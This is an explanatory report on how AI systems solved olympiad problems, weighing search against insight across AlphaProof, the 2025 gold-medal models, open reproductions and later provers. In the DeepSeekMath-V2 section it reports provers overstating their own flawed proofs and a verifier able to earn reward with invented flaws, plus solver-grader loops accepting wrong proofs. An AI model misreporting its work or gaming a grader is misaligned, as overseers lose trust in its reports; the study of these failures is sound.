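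AlphaProof's slow gains from larger search budgets also show how much it does with little search. If the problems it solves on the smallest budget are among those it solves on the largest, then about 60% of its successes in algebra and half of those in number theory need only two minutes on one chip. Two minutes still allow a small tree search with Lean checking every step, so these are not single attempts, but they are far from the exhaustive search that a 500-day budget suggests.

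The remaining problems require steeply increasing amounts of compute. The last tenfold increase, from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem, raised the share of combinatorics problems solved by 3 percentage points and left nearly 80% unsolved. Using 500 TPU-days means running about 170 chips for three days.

### The 2024 olympiad

People at Google DeepMind translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand, since a proof of the wrong statement would have earned no marks.

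Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, and Lean can check a proof only once somebody has written the answer into the statement. *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025) quotes the AlphaProof paper's explanation of how the team handled this. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model with access to Python, produced hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them for all four problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. This was another round of guessing and checking, on top of the search for each proof.

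AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Each solution got full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold threshold. Google DeepMind reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others.

The proofs of Problems 2 and 6 are very different. Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a stays the same once n is large enough. The only such pair is a = b = 1, and the key to proving this is the number ab + 1. For certain large n, ab + 1 divides both a^n + b and b^n + a, so it must divide their constant common divisor. For other large n, a^n and b^n both leave remainder 1 when divided by ab + 1, so ab + 1 must divide both b + 1 and a + 1. This is possible only if a and b are both 1.

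AlphaProof found this argument, which is essentially one of the official solutions. It first proved what would follow if ab + 1 divided the common divisor and only then proved that it does, which is an unusual order. Once a solver thinks of ab + 1, the rest is fairly routine, so here the search found what a contestant would recognise as the trick.

Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

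f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for one such function. The answer is two. For example, if f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, then f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise.

Human solutions usually prove general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice and that it takes every rational value. It therefore has an inverse, which they use to simplify the problem. AlphaProof's proof appears to establish almost no general facts. It substitutes one pair of values after another into the rule, splits into cases according to which equation holds, and follows each case to a contradiction. The proof is correct but gives a reader little sense of why the answer is two.

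On a strict view, this is evidence of stamina more than insight. A contestant who worked that way would probably run out of time or lose track of the cases, whereas Lean records them without error. But the network did guide the search. Infinitely many values can be put into the rule, and most don't help. The network had only a few suggestions at each position, so it had to pick out useful substitutions over a long chain of steps.

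The two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. In Problem 5, one of the two, a snail has to cross a board with hidden monsters, and the solver must find how many attempts guarantee success. About a third of the contestants got full marks on it. AlphaProof failed on this problem even though it solved another that fewer than 1% of contestants could do. The correct answer to Problem 5, three attempts, was among Gemini's guesses, so the missing part was the proof.

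AlphaProof's results fit two explanations. One is that this sort of problem suits Lean badly. People can easily picture a strategy for the snail, but in Lean it becomes a function that takes everything learned on earlier attempts and returns the next path. The other is that combinatorics relies less on standard techniques, so practice on other problems transfers less. If the first is right, better libraries and more practice problems should raise the low scores. The second would be more worrying for AI research, where existing techniques often do not fit the valuable questions.

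### How much search the training replaced

AlphaProof's published solve rates come from the trained network, so they do not show how much training reduced the search. Wang and colleagues measured this in their open system. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 contest problems and compared its searches before and after reinforcement learning. On the 151 problems it could solve at every stage compared, the average search tree shrank from 2,368 positions to 119, and the average proof from 21.7 steps to 5.2.

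This reduction comes partly from doing more in each step. The median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean's median time to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds. If these medians are a fair guide, a twentyfold cut in positions amounts to a roughly five- or sixfold cut in actual work, which is still large and is direct evidence of amortised search.

More search after training also added little. The model solved 188 of 244 problems from an easier benchmark of mostly school-level contest mathematics with 512 simulations per search, and 195 with 8,192. But each problem got up to 32 separate searches, so even the smaller setting allowed about 16,000 simulations per problem.

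The amount of practice seems to matter most for hard problems. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing used for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. It solved half the problems in the same easier benchmark with 16 attempts per problem, but Kripner and Straka say it falls short of IMO level. Its network is a third the size of AlphaProof's, so practice may not account for the whole difference.

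AlphaProof's network picks a handful of tactics from an unlimited number and often needs only minutes to complete a proof, so it is not a brute-force searcher. It learned to choose tactics by practising on millions of problems, with a nearly perfect check on each result. This is good evidence that trial and error can turn into quick judgement on similar problems when each attempt takes little computation. An AI system that took over AI research could benefit in the same way only if it had a comparable supply of practice. AlphaProof needed 86 seconds per problem to get a reliable verdict, far less than most machine learning experiments take.

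### Formal provers since 2024

Formal provers did better at the 2025 IMO, but none got a perfect score. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five of the six problems from its system, Aristotle, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four, a silver-medal performance. As in 2024, the provers needed the questions in a form they could handle.

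The design of these systems has also changed. AlphaProof's network produces one tactic at a time and receives Lean's feedback after each. Kripner and Straka group Seed-Prover with provers built on large language models, which reason at length and write whole proofs as text, and note that it also makes heavy use of Lean's feedback. They report that Seed-Prover solves 99.6% of the easier benchmark. They consider it an open question whether a small model with a tree search could compete with the same amount of compute.

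AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, also does away with the hand translation. Researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and it writes the Lean statement and then the proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). At the 2026 IMO it produced Lean-checked solutions to all six problems.

Its results on the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, give an idea of the effort involved. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, eight of them within exam time. It received each half of the exam only after that half had begun, so it could not have practised on the problems beforehand. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the public collection of its proofs, lists the time and tokens for each problem. The first three look like this:

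| Problem | Time | Tokens | Lines in the Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 minutes | 7 million | 652 |
| A2 | 185 minutes | 6 million | 556 |
| A3 | 165 minutes | 8 million | 1,333 |

Contestants have three hours for each set of six problems, so the system was not fast on any one of them. Seven million tokens would fill more than 200 of the longest reasoning passes that Huang and Yang could get from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at a generous 50 tokens per line, the proof of A1 comes to about 33,000 tokens, less than half a percent of the total. The rest went on reasoning, intermediate results, failed drafts and repairs. The token count does not separate these, so it cannot show how many of the failures AxiomProver caught by reasoning and how many it needed Lean to find.

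## The 2025 gold medals: exam conditions, disclosures and expert reading of the proofs

AlphaProof and AxiomProver could test their drafts in Lean, but in July 2025 two systems reached a gold-medal score at the IMO without a proof checker. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave a language model the official problem statements, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Both got full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and nothing on Problem 6, for a total of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Marcus and Davis (2025) report in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher and 45 scored the same.

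These results look like better evidence of insight than AlphaProof's because, without a checker, nothing outside the model indicates that a step has failed. How much better depends on how hard the problems were and on what happened during the exam, which the companies have only partly described.

### Who ran the tests and who marked them

OpenAI ran its own test. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, reprints the announcement by Alexander Wei, who led the work. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools and no internet. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The team adds in Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that it hired the markers from outside the company. The team gave the model the problems at about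 one in the morning, after the contestants had finished and the problems were public.

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it worked within the competition's time limit and that IMO coordinators graded and certified its proofs by the criteria they use for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called the proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". According to a note at the end of the announcement, the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not validate the system, process or model.

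Some people who marked the contest objected to the word "officially". In *IMO 2025*, volunteer grader sragavan99 (2025) called claims that used it misrepresentations at best, because asking a couple of graders for an opinion is very different from the full marking process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a forum post, describes company representatives who walked around the closing party with laptops and asked coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. The post also notes that no formal rules governed the AI entries. A company that did badly could keep its result private, whereas the IMO publishes contestants' scores even when they are zero.

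The dispute casts little doubt on the proofs. Both companies posted them, and Davis and Marcus accept all ten as correct. The exam conditions are less certain because the only evidence for them is the companies' own account. According to Scientific American, Dolinar said that the IMO could not check the methods, the amount of computing or whether people had helped.

### What the companies disclosed

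OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and far more test-time compute (computation spent on a problem after training). Its model worked for hours, compared with seconds or minutes for earlier reasoning models. Sheryl Hsu, a member of the team, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that the extra time brought surprising gains. She also credited a way of grading outputs that are not single answers. Presumably the model wrote proofs in training and some kind of judge scored them, but OpenAI has not described the judge.

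The account of the exam changed over the following days. Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, first said that the model had received very little IMO-specific work and used no special evaluation framework, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Later, in the podcast, Noam Brown said that the team had also scaled up parallel compute, with a "multi-agent component", and that he could not go into the techniques. Both statements can be true if the parallel agents belong to OpenAI's general system, but a reader of the first would probably have pictured one model writing a single chain of reasoning. Brown also said in a post that OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Jiang (2025) preserves the post in *openai claiming gold medal results*, a Lean forum thread.

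Google disclosed from the start that its model used "parallel thinking", which Luong and Lockhart describe as exploring several solutions at once and combining them before answering. Google also trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques on proofs and other multi-step reasoning. Thang Luong, who led the project, explained in Ars Technica's *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad* that models trained only on final answers often reach the right answer with incomplete reasoning. Google therefore used full written solutions, and also gave the model a curated set of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems.

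The hints and the solutions were not essential. Vinay Ramasesh, a Google DeepMind researcher, said that a Deep Think system without IMO problems or IMO instructions got the same score, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. Training on proofs could still explain the result, and it could matter much more than a few hints.

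Both companies used trial and error in training and ran parallel work during the exam. Neither has published how much compute it used, how many attempts it made at each problem, or how its system chose which proof to submit. The 4.5-hour time limit still allows many attempts, because it restricts how long each copy of a model can run but not how many copies can run at once. A thousand copies can do 4,500 hours of work in one session. Writing in Scientific American, the mathematician Emily Riehl compares choosing the best of several attempts to letting a group of students work separately and submit only their best solution, which would probably raise human scores too.

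### What came out later

Google has since released more than OpenAI, but not the missing numbers. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a paper on a later version of Deep Think, describes parallel thinking as exploring several branches of a proof at once and likens it to earlier work on tree search. That version also ran a long chain of checks on its output. A graph in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows the 2025 gold system scoring higher on olympiad problems as its compute rises. The graph has no absolute figures, so it doesn't show how much compute the system used in the contest.

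The most useful disclosure is about how Google developed its systems rather than about the exam. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the test problems that Google used while preparing for the contest. The hardest set has 30 proof problems, arranged as five complete IMO exams. The team tested 170 internal systems on this set, and human experts graded the answers. If every system attempted all 30 problems, the experts read about 5,100 proofs.

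Google's researchers needed a lot of trial and error to produce a gold-medal system, and this is the kind of trial and error at issue in the debate about AI research. They built many versions and tested them on hard problems that were expensive to mark. The finished system may have solved the contest problems by reasoning, but the researchers had to run experiments to find out which version could do that.

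The contest was still a fair test of the final system. Choosing the best of 170 versions tends to exaggerate the winner's score on the problems used to choose it, because some of its success there is luck. It can't exaggerate the score on the contest problems, which were unpublished when the choice was made.

### The difficulty of the 2025 problems

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were too easy to reveal much. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problems in steps of five, where 5 is very easy by IMO standards, 15 somewhat easy, 25 medium and 40 hard. A problem rated 50 is "brutal", the hardest level still usable in an exam, and typically only a handful of contestants solve one.

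The ratings for 2024 and 2025 look very different:

| Problem | 2024 rating | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2025 rating | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 25 | Solved | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 45 | Not solved | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 10 | Solved | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 35 | Not solved | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 40 | Solved | 50 | Not solved |

An IMO usually has two hard problems. In 2025 there was only one, and no problem was rated between 25 and 50 for difficulty. A system that could only just solve a problem rated 25 would therefore have scored 35 points, the same as one that could solve a problem rated 45. The prose systems beat the 2024 score by one problem, but none of the problems they solved was as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved. Epoch AI adds that Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad that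 May.

Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, though the natural guess, leaving a diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048. No language model found even the right number, let alone a proof that fewer tiles are not enough. Six contestants solved the problem completely. OpenAI's team used a lot of compute on it, and the model returned "No answer". Wei said in the podcast that hard combinatorics often needs "leaps of insight", and that models do better on problems made up of many smaller steps.

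Chen describes the ratings in his guide as a personal opinion, and in *MOHS was a mistake* (Chen, 2024) he regrets how much students argue over them. A more serious problem for AI is that the scale measures difficulty for well-trained people. Problem 1 has the lowest rating on the 2025 paper. Yet Epoch AI notes that no public model solved it in an independent test shortly after the contest, while the best of them solved Problem 3, rated 25. Going by that test, solving Problem 1 was new for AI, despite its low rating.

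Google's later figures support Epoch AI's conclusion without relying on the ratings. The gold system got 65.7% of the marks on the five practice papers, or about 28 points per paper, seven fewer than it got at the contest. On the three papers of new problems, it averaged about 26. So the 2025 exam suited this system, and in a typical year it would probably have scored close to the gold threshold or below it.

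The same figures are evidence against the idea that Google's gold system was repeating solutions it had seen. It scored 69% on the 2025 US olympiad problems, which were already public, and 61% on the new problems. A system that mostly recalled old solutions should have dropped much further. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, by comparison, fell from 76% to 11%.

Epoch AI had warned before the exam, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, that even a gold medal could mean little if no problem required much creativity. This warning was about what the 2025 problems could show, not the limits of AI today. Luong and Mirrokni report that by January 2026 Deep Think scored up to 90% on the same five practice papers, or about 38 points per paper. AxiomProver later solved all six problems at the 2026 IMO.

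### Two of the proofs

Problem 1 concerns the points (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers with a + b ≤ n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points along each side. The solver has to cover them all with n different lines and find how many of those lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

The key step is to show that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's boundary contains 3n − 3 points, and a line that doesn't run along a side meets the boundary at most twice. So n such lines cover at most 2n boundary points, which is too few. The line along the side isn't sunny, and removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces every larger case to n = 3, where a short check of the six points shows that the number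 of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

Chen's solution covers the reduction from n to 3 in one sentence, while Epoch AI found that both AI proofs take paragraphs of algebra to reach it. A person can see that removing one side of a triangle leaves a smaller triangle. Epoch AI suspects that the models had no such picture and used symbols instead, and it guesses that this only required more thinking time.

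Problem 3 has the highest rating of the five. It concerns functions f, from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, for which f(a) always divides

b^a − f(b)^f(a).

The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such function and every n.

Since the rule holds for every a and b, a solver can put in any numbers. Setting both to n shows that f(n) divides n^n. Putting in primes shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose some odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that r also divides r^n − 1, which is impossible because that number is one less than a multiple of r. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. Setting b = 3 then shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides this number is at most 4n. One such function reaches this bound with f(4) = 16,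 so c = 4.

Both AI proofs follow this route with small variations. Epoch AI describes the problem as one you can solve if you "just do what's obvious". That seems fair, but the moves are obvious mainly to people who have solved many problems of this type and learned to try equal values and primes. A model trained on thousands of similar problems would produce these moves readily for the same reason. We therefore can't tell from Problem 3 whether a model used insight or amortised search, the trial and error that took place in training.

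### What an inelegant proof shows

The clearest example of inelegance is OpenAI's proof of Problem 2, a geometry problem. Davis and Marcus found that the model had turned the whole diagram into equations and worked through more than 300 lines of algebra. Google's model gave the kind of classical argument the problem's setters probably had in mind. Davis and Marcus think the difference may reflect a limit in the OpenAI model's understanding.

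There is a good case for that view. A solver that sees a short proof has no reason to write a long one. Long calculation also works only in subjects like mathematics, where each line of algebra follows with certainty from the last and takes almost no effort to produce. An AI researcher can't use 300 lines of algebra to find out whether a new training method will work. If the 2025 systems solved the exam problems by long calculation, little of that success would carry over to research that depends on experiments.

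But a finished proof is a poor record of how the solver found it. Wei called the style of his model's proofs "a little atrocious" and said the team had not worked much on making them readable. An inelegant proof can still contain the elegant idea. In Problem 1, the three sides of the triangle are three separate cases. For two of them, a written proof has to shift the remaining points back to the starting position and confirm that sunny lines stay sunny. Much of the algebra may be this step written out in full. Even for a purely algebraic proof, the model would have to choose sensible equations and then write hundreds of lines without a mistake, with no calculator or algebra program.

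Expert readers also disagree about the same proofs. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's and Google's proofs of Problem 1 logically similar. A commenter on the coordinator's post thought that OpenAI's took the route most people would, while Google's was less intuitive but proved a neat general result along the way. Davis and Marcus found OpenAI's considerably longer and less well organised than Google's. If careful readers can't agree on which proof is closer to human thinking, a proof's style is weak evidence for or against insight.

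A better test is a problem that the long route can't solve. Problem 6 was one, and both systems failed it. The snail problem from 2024, which AlphaProof also missed, may be another. Epoch AI tried it six times on the public version of Deep Think, which was weaker than the gold system, and got a wrong answer every time. *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, a fuller assessment by Epoch AI that Google commissioned, found that the public version showed limited creativity, though perhaps a more conceptual approach to geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had described his company's proofs as "genuinely creative". The evidence favours Epoch AI's more modest view that the systems of mid-2025 could carry out long arguments whose main ideas were easy to find.

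### What a single submission shows

Epoch AI was more impressed by the systems' reliability. Each could submit only one proof per problem, and the ten proofs that earned marks had no logical gaps. Checking prose proofs automatically is very hard, so the systems had to avoid gaps on their own. If each proof had a 74% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct only about 5% of the time.

OpenAI's "No answer" on Problem 6 supports the same conclusion. Brown said that mathematicians' main complaint about earlier models was that they gave convincing but wrong answers to questions they couldn't solve. An AI researcher that reports when it has no answer would waste far fewer experiments. The team could also follow the model's confidence in its written reasoning, which contained "good" when things were going well and remarks such as "Seems hard" when they were not, so the model was catching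 failed lines of thought without outside help.

Most of the evidence against reliable self-checking comes from Google's own tests. Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into four grades, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. The gold system chose the right grade 50.2% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Its average error was about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. This test is stricter than an exam requires, because a system can confuse a worthless proof with a slightly useful one and still recognise a complete one. But the gold system also lost a third of the marks on the practice papers, so its clean record at the contest partly reflects the easier problems. Luong and Lockhart do not report whether the system submitted a wrong proof for Problem 6.

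Hidden attempts might seem to explain the clean record, but they can't do so alone. Applied to five equally hard problems, the earlier formula for 128 attempts gives these chances:

| Attempts that are correct | Wrong proofs the check accepts | Chance of a correct submission | Chance of five out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1% | 66% | 12% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 89% | 56% |
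| 50% | 5% | 95% | 78% |

A system that rarely writes a correct proof needs an extremely accurate check to submit five correct proofs in a row, while a system that is right half the time needs only a fairly good check. The results of Luong and colleagues make an extremely accurate check implausible, so the gold systems were probably producing correct proofs of these problems fairly often. This inference rests on made-up round numbers, and a system that combines its attempts, as Google's did, could do better than the formula allows.

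The exam score shows that the two systems could solve new problems of easy to medium olympiad difficulty within a time limit, and could recognise a good proof well enough to submit it. It can't show how many attempts each proof took. Regardless of the number, the systems had to catch their own failures without the proof checking that Lean provided for AlphaProof. The number of attempts is easier to establish for public models, because the researchers who reproduced the result with them published their procedures.

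## Open reproductions that count the attempts and the checks

Soon after the 2025 olympiad, Huang and Yang matched the two companies' result with publicly available models. Their procedure solved Problems 1 to 5 with each of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The first two models came out before the contest, but GPT-5 came out after it and may have been trained on the problems. Huang and Yang published their code and prompts, so other researchers could examine how much of the result came from the models and how much from repeated attempts and checks.

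### Choosing among 32 proofs, and repairing one

The baseline comes from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on new competitions as soon as the problems are public. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and compared its own proofs in a knockout tournament, and human experts then graded the winning proof. GPT-5 scored 16 points out of 42 (38%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 (32%). Huang and Yang give Grok 4's score as 21%, but Balunovic and colleagues list 5 points, or 12%. A bronze medal required 19 points.

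Even these scores depended on selection. One of the experts read some of the discarded proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the tournament. Some discarded proofs seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more errors, so the models did not choose on style alone.

Huang and Yang's procedure puts more effort into repair. The model writes a proof, then gets a second allowance of thinking tokens to improve it. The same model, given new instructions, acts as a verifier and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, such as a false statement or a broken inference, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. The verifier skips everything that depends on a critical error, but when it finds a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks the rest. The model then revises the proof and the verifier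 checks it again, until the proof passes five checks in a row or fails too many times.

No outside check takes part in this loop, so the failed drafts resemble a contestant's rough paper more than a series of experiments.

The comparison with the baseline is uneven, however, because the loop can use far more computing. Huang and Yang say only that they ran it "some number of times". When Luong and colleagues tested the published code, they allowed up to 30 rounds of checking and repair in each run, and up to 100 runs per problem. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, calculate that one problem could take up to 6,000 calls to the model and cost $1,920 under these limits. Their own runs suggested that about $372 was more typical. Choosing among 32 proofs from the same model cost MathArena about $18 per problem. The rise from 32% to five solved problems therefore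 reflects both the criticism and the many more attempts.

In their early experiments, Huang and Yang told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinate geometry on Problem 2. When they removed these hints and changed nothing else, the procedure still found both proofs but needed more computation. For a human contestant, choosing the method is part of the insight, but here a longer search could make up for the missing hints.

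The longer search did not help on Problem 6, where all three models failed. Gemini's final text gave the natural but wrong answer, 4,048, and based it on a false claim about where a tile can lie.

### When the solver and the grader agree on a wrong proof

Passing five checks in a row was weak evidence that a proof was correct on harder problems. Luong and colleagues ran the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 advanced practice problems that Google had used to prepare for the contest. It returned an accepted proof for 28 of them, but human experts gave it 24.8% of the marks, compared with 17.6% for a single answer from the same model. The 24.8% is about 52 of 210 marks, enough for at most seven complete proofs, so at least 21 of the 28 accepted proofs must have been wrong or incomplete.

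Dang and colleagues call this failure a "cognitive well". The solver revises its proof after each round of grading, so it removes the errors the grader finds and keeps those the grader misses. After enough rounds, the grader finds no more errors, even if the main idea is wrong. Using the same model in both roles makes this worse, because the solver and grader are likely to miss the same errors.

In one accepted text, the solver wrote that it had proved two partial results but could not finish the problem, which asked for all functions with a certain property. The verifier apparently checked the partial results, found them true and passed the whole text. Dang and colleagues ran the verifier on this text 20 more times, and it accepted the text six times. When they deleted the admission that the proof was incomplete, it accepted the text in none of 20 runs. Huang and Yang had told the solver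 to report partial results honestly and the verifier to check every step. Both instructions are sensible, but together they let an incomplete solution pass.

At an acceptance rate of 6 in 20, a text would pass five checks in a row only about once in 400 tries. But a procedure with up to 100 runs, each with many rounds, has many chances to accept a text by accident. The number of runs therefore affects how reliable the result is, as well as how much computation it takes.

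Dang and colleagues' remedy is to test the doubtful parts of a proof separately. Their system picks out the unproved claims that a draft depends on, removes the surrounding argument, and gives each claim to fresh copies of the model. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove its opposite. If a copy proves the opposite, that gives the solver a reason to abandon the idea instead of refining it.

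On the same 30 problems, this system scored 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the separate tests it scored 34.3%, even though Dang and colleagues let it use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full system used on its hardest problem. It used those tokens for further rounds of solving and grading, so the difference is good evidence that the kind of check matters independently of the amount of computing. The full system cost about $41 per problem, roughly a ninth of the estimate for Huang and Yang's procedure.

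The evidence for why it works is weaker. Dang and colleagues believe that a flawed proof impairs the model's judgement of the claims inside it. Of 73 claims, the model could settle 30 in isolation but only 25 when it also saw the original problem and earlier drafts. They stress that 20 of the 30 successes became failures. But 15 of the other 43 claims must then have gone from failure to success, so much of the change could be chance.

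### Training the grader

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to improve the grader by training it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Shao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that reads a proof, lists its flaws and predicts the score, without seeing a reference solution. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so predicting 0.5 for a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

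A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the error it reports doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. That improvement is partly circular because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the rating.

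The prover also has to judge itself. It writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof. The proof's score from the verifier counts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment counts for 24%. If the meta-verifier finds no fault with the honest assessments, the rewards are:

| Proof | The prover's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
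| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The prover therefore earns some reward for admitting that its proof is flawed, but none for claiming that a wrong proof is correct. Shao and colleagues had found that a prover without this training tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples with reliable labels. Shao and colleagues collected many verifier reports on each new proof and used meta-verifier votes to check the flaws listed in them. A proof got a low score if the votes confirmed enough reports of a flaw, and a 1 if they confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof with an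 error that neither model can detect would enter the training data labelled as correct.

On the hardest problems, the finished system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revises the 64 best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Dang and colleagues put the limit at more than 64,000 model calls and over $3,000 per problem.

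Experts confirmed that the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. All three exams were public before Shao and colleagues published, so they are weaker tests than a live contest. On the advanced practice problems, the system scored 61.9%, compared with 24.8% for Huang and Yang's procedure and 65.7% for Google's gold-medal system. The trained grader probably explains much of the improvement over Huang and Yang's procedure, but the base model and the computing budget also changed.

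Shao and colleagues describe this training as an alternative to "blind trial-and-error", because the prover has the verifier's scoring criteria and can fix its proof before submitting it. That description is fair for a single answer from the trained prover, but the full system still relies on thousands of attempts and checks for the hardest problems.

### Nemotron at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA's entry at the 2026 IMO provides a much more detailed count of attempts and checks, this time from a live contest. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works entirely in ordinary language, with no proof checker, other tools or internet access. The system took part officially and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold. The IMO's graders gave it full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point on each of the other two.

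The system combines three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model with 550 billion parameters. The general version is the one NVIDIA had already released. The example-trained version also learned from about 415,000 worked examples. Roughly 70% of these show a model checking a proof or reviewing another check, and only 14% are proofs written from scratch. The RL version was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general version had solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Like AlphaProof's scheduler, this selection focuses training on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

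On each contest problem, the three versions first wrote 384 proofs. Each version worked from eight sets of instructions, such as "look for a counterexample" or "prove small lemmas first", and wrote 16 proofs from each. The example-trained and RL versions then each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If no proof passed, the system sent up to 16 of the best back to all three versions with criticisms, and they wrote 192 revised proofs per round. The search could last up to eight rounds. At the end, all three versions scored each finalist 16 times, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average.

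Moshkov and colleagues report the computing for each problem, measured in tokens and in hours on NVIDIA's GB200 chips:

| Problem | Points | Tokens until the submitted proof | GPU-hours until then | Tokens in all | GPU-hours in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.57 million | 12 | 218 million | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 479 | 318 million | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 641 million | 1,388 |
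| 4 | 7 | 20.4 million | 43 | 231 million | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 36.4 million | 77 | 253 million | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 613 | 650 million | 1,246 |
| Total | 30 | 707 million | 1,464 | 2.31 billion | 4,785 |

The system had found all six submitted proofs after using 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours. The larger totals also include the rest of each round already under way and the continued search on Problems 3 and 6 until time ran out. Spread over the two sessions, 4,785 GPU-hours is equivalent to about 530 GPUs running for nine hours.

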